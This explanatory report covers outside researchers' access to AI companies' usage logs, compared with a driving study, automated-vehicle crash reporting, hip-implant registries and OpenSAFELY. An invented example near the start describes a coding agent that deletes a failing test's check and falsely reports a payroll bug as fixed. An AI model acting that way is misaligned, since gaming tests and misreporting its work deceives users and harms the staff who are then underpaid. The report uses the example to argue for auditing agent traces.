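# Independent researcher access to real-world deployment data from AI companies

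## What deployment data are and who can see them now

Deployment data are the records of an AI system in real use: the prompts people type, the model's outputs, its calls to other software, metadata about each exchange, flags from safety filters, and incident reports. The companies that run the systems hold most of these records, and the volume is enormous. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that by June 2025 people were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day to the consumer version of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Outside researchers see almost none of these data directly. They rely on statistics that the companies publish, their own tests, and much smaller collections of conversations that users have agreed to share.

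There are serious arguments on both sides of the dispute over whether outsiders should see more. In *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the US digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, Nicholas (2024) argued that lawmakers were regulating AI without evidence of how people use it. Nicholas also described privacy and confidentiality as obstacles to access, since people ask chatbots for medical advice and therapy, employees paste in source code and confidential business data, and few of them expect a stranger to read it.

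### The records that one request leaves

In an invented example, a developer at a small payroll firm asks a coding agent to fix a bug that puts the wrong tax on some payslips. A coding agent is an AI system that can read files, run commands and edit code on its own. The agent searches the code, edits two files and runs the firm's automated tests. One test still fails. The agent deletes the check inside that test, runs the tests again, and reports that it has fixed the bug. Three weeks later, some of the firm's clients underpay their staff.

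| Record | What it contains here | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The developer's request and any pasted error message | AI company |
| Output | The closing message announcing the fix | AI company |
| Agent trace | Every file opened, command run and edit made, including the deleted check | AI company, sometimes also the developer's machine |
| Metadata | Account type, country, time, model version, running time, amount of text generated | AI company |
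| Safety flags | An automatic note that the files held salaries, or that the agent altered a test | AI company |
| User reaction | A thumbs-down, a retry, an angry follow-up, or nothing | AI company |
| Code history | The accepted change and its later reversal | Payroll firm |
| Incident and complaint records | Emails from underpaid staff, the firm's own inquiry, perhaps a support ticket | Mostly the payroll firm |

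The row that matters most in this story is the agent trace, the step-by-step record of what an agent read, decided and did during a task. Someone with only the prompt and the output would count the session as a success. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends analysing such logs to understand what systems can do and what they tend to do. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, wrote in the June edition of its Economic Index that chat transcripts "no longer fully capture how people are using AI".

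The last two rows of the table present a different problem, because the AI company may not have the data. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) distinguishes what an AI developer holds from what the organisations using its tools hold, and notes that often nobody collects the latter. Some business customers also have agreements under which the AI company keeps no record of their use. Even if an AI company opened its whole archive, the payroll firm's losses would not be in it.

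### What real use reveals that tests cannot

An evaluator who gives a coding agent a few thousand prepared tasks before release can learn that it sometimes tampers with tests, but not how often it does so in real codebases, whose codebases those are, or whether anyone lost money. Some behaviour may not appear in the laboratory at all. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) gives this as a reason why outside researchers and users often notice things that internal teams miss.

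Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every million messages. A test of 10,000 prompts would have about a 1% chance of producing that answer, even if the prompts perfectly resembled real use. At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, the chatbot would give that answer about 2,600 times a day.

Five hundred alarming transcripts are not enough to establish that a problem is common. Researchers also need the denominator, the total amount of use, to calculate how often the problem occurs. Nicholas gives an example from 2024, when researchers found that leading chatbots often gave wrong information about US elections. Google then stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering election questions anywhere in the world. Without knowing how many people had been asking these questions, and what they asked, nobody outside Google could judge whether the block did more good by preventing misinformation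 than harm by withholding useful answers.

Researchers calculating a rate from deployment data can usually choose from more than one denominator. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent. Fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex in the previous four weeks, yet it produced 16.5% of the text that ChatGPT and Codex together generated for individuals. A fault that occurs only in agents could therefore look negligible per user but substantial per unit of output.

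Usage records can also show how individual users behave, if the analyst can follow the same people over time. At Microsoft Research, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of the Bing Copilot chatbot over six months of 2024. Users as a group moved towards harder tasks, mainly because new users differed from earlier adopters, while individuals barely changed. A company looking only at the overall trend might have concluded that its users were learning.

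The consequences of use are the hardest to observe because a log ends when the conversation does. Nicholas points out that a request for an email demanding an overdue payment could come from a fraudster or from someone owed money by an acquaintance. One remedy is to link usage records to other data. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions and found that the people who delegated most to Claude were also the most optimistic about their own work. Those answers still record users' expectations rather than what happened to them.

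### What companies publish about their own users

In August 2024 Nicholas wrote that AI companies revealed almost nothing about how people used their products. The companies now publish a good deal, nearly all of it as aggregates, meaning counts, shares or summaries that cover many users and contain no individual records.

The ChatGPT study of September 2025 is the best known. Chatterji and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 onwards and picked one message from each. The researchers never saw the text of the messages, only the labels that a language model assigned after software had removed personal details. The model read each message, with up to ten earlier messages for context, and sorted it into fixed categories, such as whether it was related to work and which of 24 kinds of request it contained.

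To compare occupations, the researchers matched about 130,000 users to publicly available employment data inside a "data clean room", a system that let them run only pre-approved calculations and kept each side's records hidden from the other. The system also applied a minimum group size, a rule that suppresses any result based on fewer than a set number of people or conversations, in this case 100. If the sample had included only 99 anaesthesiologists, the output would have hidden them or combined them into a broader group such as medical professionals.

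The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up a little under 80% of use. Programming accounted for only 4.2%, relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%, and games and role play for 0.4%. Chatterji and colleagues call the 1.9% share fairly small and contrast it with an earlier estimate, based on online posts, that ranked therapy and companionship first among all uses. At June 2025 volumes, though, 1.9% would be about 50 million messages a day.

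The sample excluded users who had opted out of having their messages used for training, users who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations, and accounts that OpenAI had banned or that were no longer active. It also excluded all business and education plans. Most of these exclusions are reasonable because they respect a user's choice or protect a minor, but the study therefore provides little evidence about teenagers or the kinds of misuse that get an account banned.

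*AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed use of M365 Copilot Chat, the assistant built into Microsoft's workplace software, in what the company calls an "eyes-off" environment. No person could look at the raw text, and only aggregates left the system, after a privacy and compliance review. Each aggregate needed at least five users from five customer organisations. That minimum is much lower than OpenAI's, and lower than the 200 users that Hicke and Tomlinson required for Bing Copilot, also at Microsoft. The study excluded educational institutions and data that Microsoft must keep within the EU.

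Looking things up and polishing text made up almost 60% of prompts. Between June and September 2025, the share for looking things up fell from 38% to 33%, while the share for polishing rose from under 22% to 28.5%. The study's headline sample is about 5.5 million sessions, but nearly all of them were used to analyze trends. The main breakdown of what people ask for uses 175,274 prompts from one week in February 2026.

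AI companies are moving from one-off papers to regular releases. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, covers July 2024 to September 2026. According to the method notes for its first version, OpenAI classifies 100,000 messages a month and applies differential privacy, adding calibrated random noise so that including or excluding any one message barely changes the results. In August the company added country-level figures, and its *From asking to doing* (2026) describes a user base of more than 1 billion people. Anthropic's index now samples conversations continuously, whereas each earlier edition drew on a single week.

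*Signals* omits business accounts and Codex, so data on agents has to come from other reports. Johnston and colleagues compared individual customers, organisations and OpenAI's own staff, and found that weekly Codex users had grown more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that Codex accounted for 64% of the text generated for business customers in June. These reports measure how much work people hand over, how long it runs and how complex it is, which would not identify the agent that deleted the payroll firm's failing check.

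### What a reader cannot check

Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the ChatGPT study because the messages are not public. To compensate, OpenAI voluntarily published most of the instructions it gave the classifying model. It also released labels for 100,000 messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so that anyone can check how the classifiers handle public text. But it withheld the instructions for the classifier that labels whether users seemed satisfied. That classifier produced the finding that good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one in July 2025.

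WildChat was also the benchmark OpenAI used to check its classifiers. Hicke and Tomlinson compared it with Bing Copilot traffic and found it heavily skewed towards expert users. Good agreement with human judges on WildChat is therefore only moderate evidence that the classifiers are accurate on ordinary people's messages. Human labels can also be unreliable. Hicke and Tomlinson had two people judge whether a user's task had been completed, and treated that measure with caution because the two agreed on 62% of the samples, a figure readers know only because the paper reports it.

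Comparisons between companies are also hard to interpret. Programming's share was 4.2% for ChatGPT, compared with 33% of work-related conversations for Claude. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the gap partly to different users and partly to a different denominator, since the Claude figure counted only conversations with a possible link to an occupation. A reader who has only the two sets of aggregates cannot tell how much each explanation contributes.

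Reports on agent use add estimates to classifications. OpenAI reported that 25.6% of sampled individual Codex users had delegated at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) noted that a model estimated those hours, from a 0.1% sample of individual users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their queries. The Next Web highlighted a thirteenfold rise in the text generated by OpenAI's legal staff, which the company presents as evidence that agents are spreading beyond engineering. It may well be, but the amount of text generated is a poor measure of legal work done. In all these reports, the company decides which questions to ask.

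### The ladder of access

Outsiders can get closer to the records than this, by degrees.

1. Published aggregates are the lowest rung. The company chooses the question, does the analysis and releases the statistics.
2. On the next rung the company runs questions that outsiders have written and hands back aggregates. Anthropic tried this in a 2026 pilot, which Anthropic believes was the first time outside researchers had run public independent studies on an AI company's own usage data; Anthropic included no data from its business customers.
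3. In a secure environment, a controlled computer system, approved researchers analyse sensitive records themselves and cannot take them away. They can notice things that nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI's clean room borrowed the locked door but allowed only pre-approved sums, which puts it nearer the second rung.
4. At the top, researchers receive the records. Anyone with a copy can check a finding or try a new question, and no one can call the copies back.

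Users can also bypass the company through data donation, in which they give researchers a copy of their own records, usually obtained through a service's export function. Nicholas considers this the easiest route to reconcile with consent, but warns that the people willing and able to donate may not resemble other users.

Proposals for auditing AI companies already go beyond the lowest level of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists the logs of deployed systems among the things a company might open to assessors, and *Key Institutional Considerations* would add incident records, complaints and interviews with staff who use the tools. Each higher level of access lets outsiders verify more but also exposes users to more risk.

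Other fields have also had to arrange research access to sensitive or privately held data. Crashes are rare, and police reports leave out similar moments that ended safely, so American researchers put recorders in volunteers' cars and recorded both. Medicine has registries, databases that record every case of a defined kind, such as every hip replacement, and follow it over time. Researchers use medical records even though they are at least as intimate as chat logs. Social media is the closest commercial match because private companies hold the data. Outsiders first sought access to it through agreements with the companies and later, in Europe, through law.

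That last comparison is limited, because much of what happens on social media is public. When children began eating laundry detergent capsules, a craze that Nicholas links to TikTok, journalists and researchers could see it and health officials could respond. If a chatbot recommended something equally dangerous in a private conversation, only the user and the company would have the evidence.

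## Recording ordinary drivers: the SHRP 2 driving study

Investigators who arrive after a car crash cannot accurately establish what the driver was doing just before it. *Overview*, a short summary of the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), describes how the programme tried to fill this gap with its Naturalistic Driving Study. Starting in 2010, American researchers put cameras and sensors in the cars of about 3,500 volunteers and recorded their everyday driving. Like an AI company's logs, the recordings are intimate, and almost all of them show nothing going wrong.

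### What the cars recorded

The researchers worked from six sites: Bloomington in Indiana, State College in Pennsylvania, Tampa Bay, Buffalo, Durham in North Carolina, and Seattle. They enrolled drivers between October 2010 and December 2013 and followed most of them for one or two years. *Association of Photopic and Mesopic Contrast Sensitivity in older drivers*, a later study of eyesight and crashes, gives the final sample as 3,541 people aged 16 to 98, while *The Impact of Line-of-Sight and Connected Vehicle Technology* gives 3,542.

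Each car carried a forward radar, four video cameras, accelerometers, a GPS receiver and a connection to the car's own electronics. While technicians installed the equipment, the driver spent two to three hours on driving assessments and medical examinations, according to *An FPGA-Based Neuro-Fuzzy Sensor for Personalized Driving Assistance*. The system then recorded every trip from ignition to engine shutoff. *A Machine Learning Framework for Automated Accident Detection Based on Multimodal Sensors* reports a total of 5,512,900 trips. They covered more than 35 million miles and produced about 2 petabytes of data. According to a National Academies handout, surveyors also recorded 12,500 miles of road in detail, so that analysts could link a driver's behaviour to the road ahead.

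The Federal Highway Administration funded the study, and the Transportation Research Board, part of the National Academies, sponsored it. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute led the work and received more than $50 million, according to Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016). The institute keeps the data in a warehouse on its own premises and has a contract to help others use them, including government agencies and carmakers. Because the institute sells no cars, an embarrassing finding about a car or its driver does it very little harm. An AI company that holds its own logs has more to lose from an embarrassing finding about its product.

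### From the open website to the secure enclave

A researcher starts at InSight, a free website of summary data. In January 2015 it held 4.3 million trip summaries, over 3,000 crashes and near-crashes, and over 15,000 "baseline events" (short samples of ordinary driving), according to the Transportation Research Board's *Release of Enhanced SHRP 2 Naturalistic Driving Study Safety Data Website* (2015). Anyone can browse as a guest or register for an account. To see more, a user takes online training in research on human subjects and passes a quiz, which the board says takes about an hour.

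Researchers who want the data itself need a data use licence. *Crashing Left vs. Right*, a study of which side of the car drivers of different ages tend to hit, followed the usual order. The team chose the variables it needed on the website, obtained approval from the University of Saskatchewan's research ethics board, and then asked the Virginia Tech institute for a licence covering those variables. Whether a study needs ethics approval depends on local rules. *The impact of road traffic context on secondary task engagement while driving* needed no approval because the dataset already existed, but it still required a licence.

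The licensing programme opened in March 2015 under an oversight committee. The Transportation Research Board's *SHRP 2 Safety Data Update* (2016) describes four types of licence. They range from one that lets a researcher take away summary data from InSight to one that allows work with identifying data inside a "secure data enclave". Most licences in the first year involved only non-identifying data.

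Face video and location traces are the main reason for the enclave. The traces show where drivers live, work and go to school, so removing names from the records would not keep them anonymous. The Transportation Research Board's *How do I get access to the Safety Data?* also describes a less direct route, in which a researcher has an algorithm run inside the enclave and receives only the results.

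InSight is free, and a copy of the data it displays costs little or nothing. For anything else, including work in the enclave, researchers pay for staff time, and the price varies greatly with the complexity of the request. Doctoral students and well-funded laboratories may both apply, but the laboratories can afford more complex requests.

This process does not require researchers to ask the drivers for permission again. The drivers volunteered for a research study, and its rules still bind later users. Because the records come from volunteers, using them counts as research on human subjects and requires a licence. The Transportation Research Board explains that licences usually run for two years, after which the researcher must return or destroy the data, and that the study's protocol requires the eventual destruction of the original recordings. The board also tightened InSight's terms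 to make clear that they forbid scraping, one of several steps towards letting qualified researchers view forward video of crashes on the site again. Unlike people who donate their chatbot logs to a study, ordinary chatbot customers have not made a choice similar to the drivers'.

### What 905 crashes showed

The best-known paper from the study, *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data* (Dingus, Guo and colleagues, 2016), analysed 905 crashes that caused injury or property damage. The full database held more than 1,600 verified crashes, but many were trivial, such as a tyre clipping a kerb. Earlier studies of this kind had recorded so few crashes that their analysts had to add near-crashes to the sample. Dingus and colleagues called theirs the first direct analysis of causes to use crashes alone.

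The researchers compared the crashes with samples of "model driving", in which analysts had checked that the driver was alert, attentive and sober. For each behaviour they calculated an odds ratio, which compares how common the behaviour was in crashes and in ordinary driving. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Because crashes are rare, a ratio of 2 means roughly double the risk. The figures below come from Virginia Tech's announcement and two summaries of the paper, one from the blog kenthink7 (2016) and one from the risk database Likelier, *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*.

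| Behaviour | Odds ratio against model driving | Share of driving time |
|---|---|---|
| Any distraction | 2.0 | More than 50% |
| Using a hand-held phone | 3.6 | 6.4% |
| Visible anger, sadness, crying or agitation | 9.8 | 0.22% |
| Alcohol or drugs | Almost 36 | Rare |

Driving well above the speed limit carried about 13 times the risk. Fatigue, error, impairment or distraction was present in nearly 90% of the crashes. Contrary to expectations, applying make-up and following too closely hardly appeared in the crashes, and drivers interacting with a child in the back seat had a lower risk than model drivers.

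Researchers could calculate these ratios because the study also recorded uneventful driving. Distraction was a factor in 68.3% of the crashes, but drivers were also distracted more than half the time when nothing happened. In crashes, the odds of distraction were 68.3 to 31.7, or about 2.15. If drivers had been distracted half the time in ordinary driving, the odds there would have been 1, and the odds ratio 2.15. The real share was above half, which lowers the ratio towards the published 2.0, although the published figure also uses the stricter comparison with model driving. With only the crash videos, a researcher could not have told whether distraction was more common in crashes than in ordinary driving.

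The share of driving time also shows which risks matter most. Driving while visibly upset is far more dangerous than driving while holding a phone, but it is much less common. Multiplying the extra risk by the share of driving time gives 2.6 × 6.4%, or about 0.17, for phones and 8.8 × 0.22%, or about 0.02, for being upset. If the ratios reflect cause and effect, hand-held phones cause more than eight times as many extra crashes as being upset does.

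Drivers were not randomly assigned to use a phone, and those who do may also take other risks, so phone use may not cause all of the added crash risk. Using model driving as the baseline also raises the ratios, because it is safer than average driving, which includes daydreaming and other distractions. The figure for emotion is much less precise than the figure for phones, because a behaviour that takes up 0.22% of driving time would appear only about 33 times in 15,000 baseline samples.

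Keeping the original video allowed later researchers to ask questions that Dingus and colleagues had not. The AAA Foundation's *Prevalence of Drowsy-Driving Crashes* re-examined the same 905 crashes to measure how much of the time drivers' eyes were closed in the minutes before impact. Researchers could measure this for 701 of the crashes, and in most of the others, glare, dark glasses or poor video hid the eyes. A table of pre-coded behaviours would have supported that study only if someone had thought to measure eye closure in advance.

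### Who volunteered, and what has changed since

The researchers found candidates through random phone calls and public advertising. They screened more than 18,000 people, about five for every driver in the final sample. Participants had to drive at least three days a week, own a mechanically sound car of a suitable type, and plan to keep it for the whole study. They also had to accept a camera pointed at their face. People who regularly drive drunk, or who cannot afford a reliable car, were probably less likely to take part.

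This bias probably affects the shares of driving time more than the odds ratios. If the volunteers used their phones less than other Americans, then 6.4% is too low for the country, but the comparison between driving with and without a phone may still hold. The cameras may also have changed behaviour, but the drivers were still distracted more than half the time, so they don't seem to have been trying especially hard to drive well.

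The study was also expensive. Virginia Tech's share alone comes to about $55,000 for each of the 905 crashes, mostly because researchers had to record so much safe driving to capture them. AI companies' systems already produce logs in the normal course of business, so the companies would only have to pay to prepare the records, check applicants and run a secure environment.

The data are also old. The last volunteers joined in 2013, before cars that could steer and brake automatically on the motorway became common. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* recorded people using such systems, but it covered only 30 drivers for six to eight weeks. SHRP 2 recorded 905 crashes, about one every 39,000 miles, so 30 commuters might have one or two in that time. Researchers studying crashes that involve automation therefore need other data, and in the United States the main public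 source is the companies' own reports.

### Crash reports without miles

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. The order covers Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the human remains responsible and must pay attention, and automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5), which can do all the driving in at least some conditions. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash.

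| What happened | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing, but none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
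| Only property damage, probably $1,000 or less | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
| Near miss | No report | No report |

Failure to report can bring a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day. The 2025 version relaxed some earlier rules. Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, criticised it for no longer requiring a report when a car using driver assistance needed towing but the crash met none of the more serious criteria.

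NHTSA publishes the reports every month, after removing personal information. Companies can ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the automation software, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions its maker designed it for, and the written narrative of the crash. The information stays hidden until NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether to grant the request. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* accepts that some technical details may be trade secrets but objects to redacting the narrative, which is often the only public explanation of how a crash happened.

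Tesla's robotaxis show why the narratives matter. For about a year, according to Electrek (2026), Tesla was the only operator of automated vehicles to redact every narrative, arguing that disclosure would harm it financially. Waymo, Zoox and others filed detailed accounts. When Tesla released its narratives in May 2026, they mostly helped the company, because they showed that human drivers had caused most of the crashes by running into or sideswiping the robotaxis. But they also revealed that a remote operator had been driving the car in at least two crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

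The change did not extend to the driver-assistance system in Tesla customers' cars, which Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving. According to a June letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Tesla still regularly redacted details of crashes involving that system. In September, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two deaths in crashes where Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, and Tesla had redacted the reasons.

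Even a complete set of narratives would not show how often these systems crash per vehicle or per mile. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the agency publishes the data, warns that companies need not disclose how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. The crash counts also depend on how well a company monitors its cars. A manufacturer whose vehicles automatically transmit crash data will report more crashes than one that learns of them only when customers call.

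Fortune (2026) tried to calculate a crash rate anyway by dividing an estimated 800,000 miles of Tesla robotaxi travel in Austin by 14 reported crashes, which gave one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla's safety report gives one minor collision every 229,000 miles for human drivers, so the robotaxis appeared to crash about four times as often. Compared with a second benchmark of one crash every 500,000 miles, they appeared to crash nearly nine times as often.

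Neither figure is a fair comparison. Robotaxis look worse because their companies must report even a $200 scrape against a bollard, which most human drivers would not report to anyone. But some of the cars had safety monitors behind the wheel, who presumably prevented some crashes and so made the robotaxis look better. With exact mileage and a consistent definition of a crash, outsiders could start to separate these effects.

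The companies have the mileage data and can publish their own crash rates. Drawing on a Reuters investigation, Senators Markey and Blumenthal argued in their letter that Tesla had used this advantage to make Full Self-Driving look safer than it was. Tesla compared its own airbag-deployment crashes with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which include many milder crashes. It also compared its cars with an older national fleet, and counted a crash against the system only if the system had been on within the previous five seconds, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. The senators asked NHTSA to require mileage, fleet size and the data behind any public safety claim.

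NHTSA had already declined to add mileage. Responding to similar requests in a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency said the order was an early-warning system for defects and was not designed to compare companies. One detailed report can justify an investigation, and NHTSA can demand mileage once it opens one. The agency also wants to limit paperwork, which it estimates at 19,208 hours a year across the industry. The concern about paperwork is somewhat persuasive for carmakers whose older systems transmit little data, but weak for robotaxi operators, which would struggle to run a fleet without knowing its mileage.

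The notice left the 2025 rules unchanged for the 106 companies they cover. NHTSA rejected proposals to collect information on near misses and to verify reports independently, but it promised to consider publishing the data in a form the public can use more easily. The Office of Management and Budget lists a separate planned rule that would identify ways to track the safety of automated vehicles. The current order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

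## Clinical registries and secure access to health records

The crash reports that American regulators collect don't include miles driven, so researchers can't calculate crash rates from them alone. Joint replacement registries do allow failure rates to be calculated, because they record every operation, including the great majority that go well. By 2007 Australia's registry had shown that patients with one new hip implant needed repeat surgery about twice as often as patients with similar implants. The manufacturer recalled the implant worldwide three years later. Health services have also found ways to let researchers analyse medical records without moving them, which an AI company might accept more readily than handing over its logs.

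### How a joint replacement registry works

A registry needs a clearly defined event. For the Australian Orthopaedic Association National Joint Replacement Registry (AOANJRR), the event is an operation to fit an artificial joint. The main outcome is a "revision", a later operation to remove, replace or add any part of that joint. Both are surgical operations, so there is little room for dispute about whether they happened.

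Zhou, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Data Resource Profile*, report that hospital staff fill in a paper form about the patient, procedure and implant at the time of surgery, and post the forms to the registry every month. Busy staff are more likely to complete a short form, but it records less detail. For example, the registry did not collect body mass index until 2015.

Australia's joint replacement registry, the AOANJRR, captures more than 99% of the country's joint replacements. It does not need patients' consent, because the federal government has declared it a quality assurance activity, but patients can opt out through a free phone line. Staff also look for missing operations by comparing the forms hospitals submit with health department records. According to the registry's *Annual Report 2009* (2009), the comparison for 2007/08 found 1,116 operations that hospitals had not reported,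 and the registry could then ask for the details. The SHRP 2 driving study had no similar way to recover data on people who did not want a camera in their car.

Because every hospital takes part, the registry can follow patients over time. A revision at a different hospital ten years later still produces a form, which staff can match to the original operation. Twice a year the registry also links its records to the national death index. Without data on deaths, an implant used mainly in frail 90-year-olds would look very durable, because many of those patients would die before it could fail.

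The surgeons' professional association owns the registry, and in 2009 a University of Adelaide centre managed and analysed the data under contract. The federal government funds the registry and, since 2009, has been able to recover some of the cost through a levy on the orthopaedic industry. Manufacturers therefore help pay for the registry but cannot withdraw its funding over a finding they dislike. The registry treats surgeons more gently than manufacturers, giving surgeons their own results confidentially but naming implants in its annual reports. By 2026 it had recorded more than 2.44 million procedures, according to the Australian Orthopaedic Association.

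### How the registry spots a failing implant

The 2009 report describes a three-stage test. In the first stage, software compares each implant's revision rate with that of others of its type. The rate is the number of revisions per 100 "component-years", where one component-year is one implant followed for one year. The software generally selects an implant if surgeons have used it at least ten times, its revision rate is more than double the rate for its type, and chance would produce that many revisions less than 5% of the time.

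Suppose implants of some type normally need one revision per 100 component-years, and 200 patients have each had a new model for a year. The expected number would be two revisions. If the registry recorded six, the rate would be three times the norm, and chance would produce six or more only about 1.7% of the time, so the software would select the model. If only 20 patients had the new model and one of them needed a revision, the rate would be five times the norm, but the software would not select it because chance would produce at least one revision about 18% of the time.

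In the second stage, the registry's directors and statisticians look for other explanations, such as an unusual mix of patients. A panel of surgeons then decides whether the annual report should name the implant. Most of the implants the software selects never get that far, usually because too few patients have them or the registry cannot rule out another cause. This protects manufacturers from false alarms, but more patients may receive a bad implant while the evidence builds up.

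### The ASR hip

DePuy Orthopaedics, a division of Johnson & Johnson, sold its Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) hip in two versions. In both, metal moved against metal. The resurfacing version, which put a metal cap on the worn head of the thigh bone, reached Australia in 2003. The conventional version, which replaced the head entirely, followed in 2004. The registry first published concerns about the resurfacing version in 2006, according to its director, Graves (2011), in *What is happening with hip replacement?*.

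The signal became clear in the AOANJRR's 2007 annual report, which covered operations up to the end of 2006. Surgeons had revised 5.16% of ASR resurfacings within two years. ASR patients were having revisions at a little over twice the rate of other resurfacing patients (hazard ratio 2.18, 95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.2), so chance was an unlikely explanation.

The ASR looked even worse in the raw rates, with 3.0 revisions per 100 component-years compared with 1.0 among all resurfacing patients with osteoarthritis. The two groups differ slightly because the second figure excludes revisions for infection. The ASR was also newer, so more of its patients were in their first year after surgery, when revisions are most common. The hazard ratio corrects for this by comparing patients at the same stage after surgery. Comparing a new AI model with an old one would require a similar correction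 if users ran into most problems in their first weeks.

Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, confirmed the high rate and took it to a group of orthopaedic surgeons, according to its account in the Senate Community Affairs Committee's *Answers to Estimates Questions on Notice* (2014). The surgeons thought the rate was probably high because the device was difficult to position correctly. DePuy agreed to give surgeons extra training, and the group recommended using the registry to check whether the training worked. Use of the implant fell sharply over the next 18 months, but the October 2009 report still showed a worrying revision rate.

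That was not a clean test of the training, because patients who had received their hips before it would keep needing revisions regardless of what surgeons learned. The registry made a better argument against blaming surgeons in its 2009 report. It noted that manufacturers often attribute high revision rates to a learning curve, but that this does not explain why most new implants don't have high rates.

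DePuy withdrew the ASR from the Australian market in December 2009, after more than 5,500 Australians had received one. It recalled both versions worldwide in August 2010, after further data came from the registry for England and Wales. Healio (2010), a medical news site, reported those figures, which were unpublished at the time. de Steiger, Hang and colleagues (2011) later used the Australian data to compare the ASR with other implants at five years.

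| Data | Time since surgery | ASR resurfacing: share revised | ASR conventional: share revised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, operations to end of 2006 | 2 years | 5.16% | Not singled out | AOANJRR |
| Australia, operations to end of 2009 | 5 years | 10.9% (other resurfacing: 4.0%) | 9.3% (other conventional: 3.4%) | de Steiger and colleagues |
| England and Wales, 2010 | 5 years | About 12% | About 13% | Healio |
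| Australia, 2011 | 6 years | 11.1% | 13.6% | Graves |

The registry did not identify the conventional version as an outlier until 2008, four years after surgeons started using it. Meanwhile, use of the ASR socket in conventional hip replacements grew from 573 operations in 2005 to 939 in 2006. By the end of 2009 the total was 4,406, and judging by the yearly counts, more than half of those operations took place after 2006. Even a nearly complete registry can identify a faulty implant only after implants fail, and patients keep receiving it until then.

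Australians disagreed about how well the system had worked. Graves called it very effective and pointed out that Australia was the first country to have the ASR withdrawn. The regulator also took credit for acting well before the rest of the world. But *Additional Comments by Independent Senator Nick Xenophon* called the regulator "unacceptably slow" in examining the registry's figures. Xenophon has a point about the resurfacing version, because the registry had published a statistically strong warning two years before the withdrawal. The registry could publish its findings but had no power to take an implant off the market.

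### What the registry could not establish

The registry could show that ASR hips needed more revisions but not why. De Steiger and colleagues found that the conventional ASR also did worse than other conventional metal-on-metal hips, so the choice of material did not fully explain the problem. Surgeons had recorded more revisions for metal sensitivity and, in the conventional version, for loosening or bone loss. Graves wrote in 2011 that the implants could wear unusually fast, releasing metal that inflamed the surrounding tissue, but that nobody had yet established the mechanism.

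Some patients also had very high levels of cobalt and chromium in their blood. The registry's forms did not record blood tests, so doctors could not use the registry to tell whether the metals were poisoning these patients, or at what level a surgeon should remove the implant.

Using revision as the main outcome also misses some harm. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the registry does not identify patients who have symptoms but never have another operation. The registry now sends patients questionnaires before surgery and six months afterwards, although only 50% to 70% completed them in the pilot. Publicity after a recall can also inflate the count, if worried patients and surgeons become quicker to choose another operation.

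Surgeons also did not assign implants at random. If they had chosen the ASR for heavier or more active patients, those patients' weight or habits might have caused some of the extra revisions. A registry can help run randomised trials, though, because it already enrols patients and records their outcomes. The Australian registry's CRISTAL trial compared two treatments for preventing blood clots in more than 15,000 people. It cost less than A$1 million, while most large surgical trials cost more than A$5 million.

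Few outcomes of AI systems are as clear as a revision. In the payroll example, the nearest equivalent is the firm's reversal of the agent's code change, and the record of that reversal belongs to the firm. A registry of such reversals would need data from customers as well as from the AI company, and someone would have to separate faulty changes from changes that customers no longer wanted.

### OpenSAFELY: taking the code to the records

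Registries work best when people know in advance what to record. In early 2020 nobody knew which patients were most likely to die of COVID-19, and the relevant details were scattered through ordinary medical records. A team working on behalf of NHS England built OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing those records inside the data centre of TPP, which supplies record-keeping software to family doctors.

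Researchers who use OpenSAFELY write their code on dummy data, invented records with the same structure as real patient records. The platform then runs the finished code on the real records, which the researchers never browse, and staff check the results for anything that might identify a patient before releasing them. Outside groups in Anthropic's 2026 pilot also started with substitute data, trying out their questions on public chats first.

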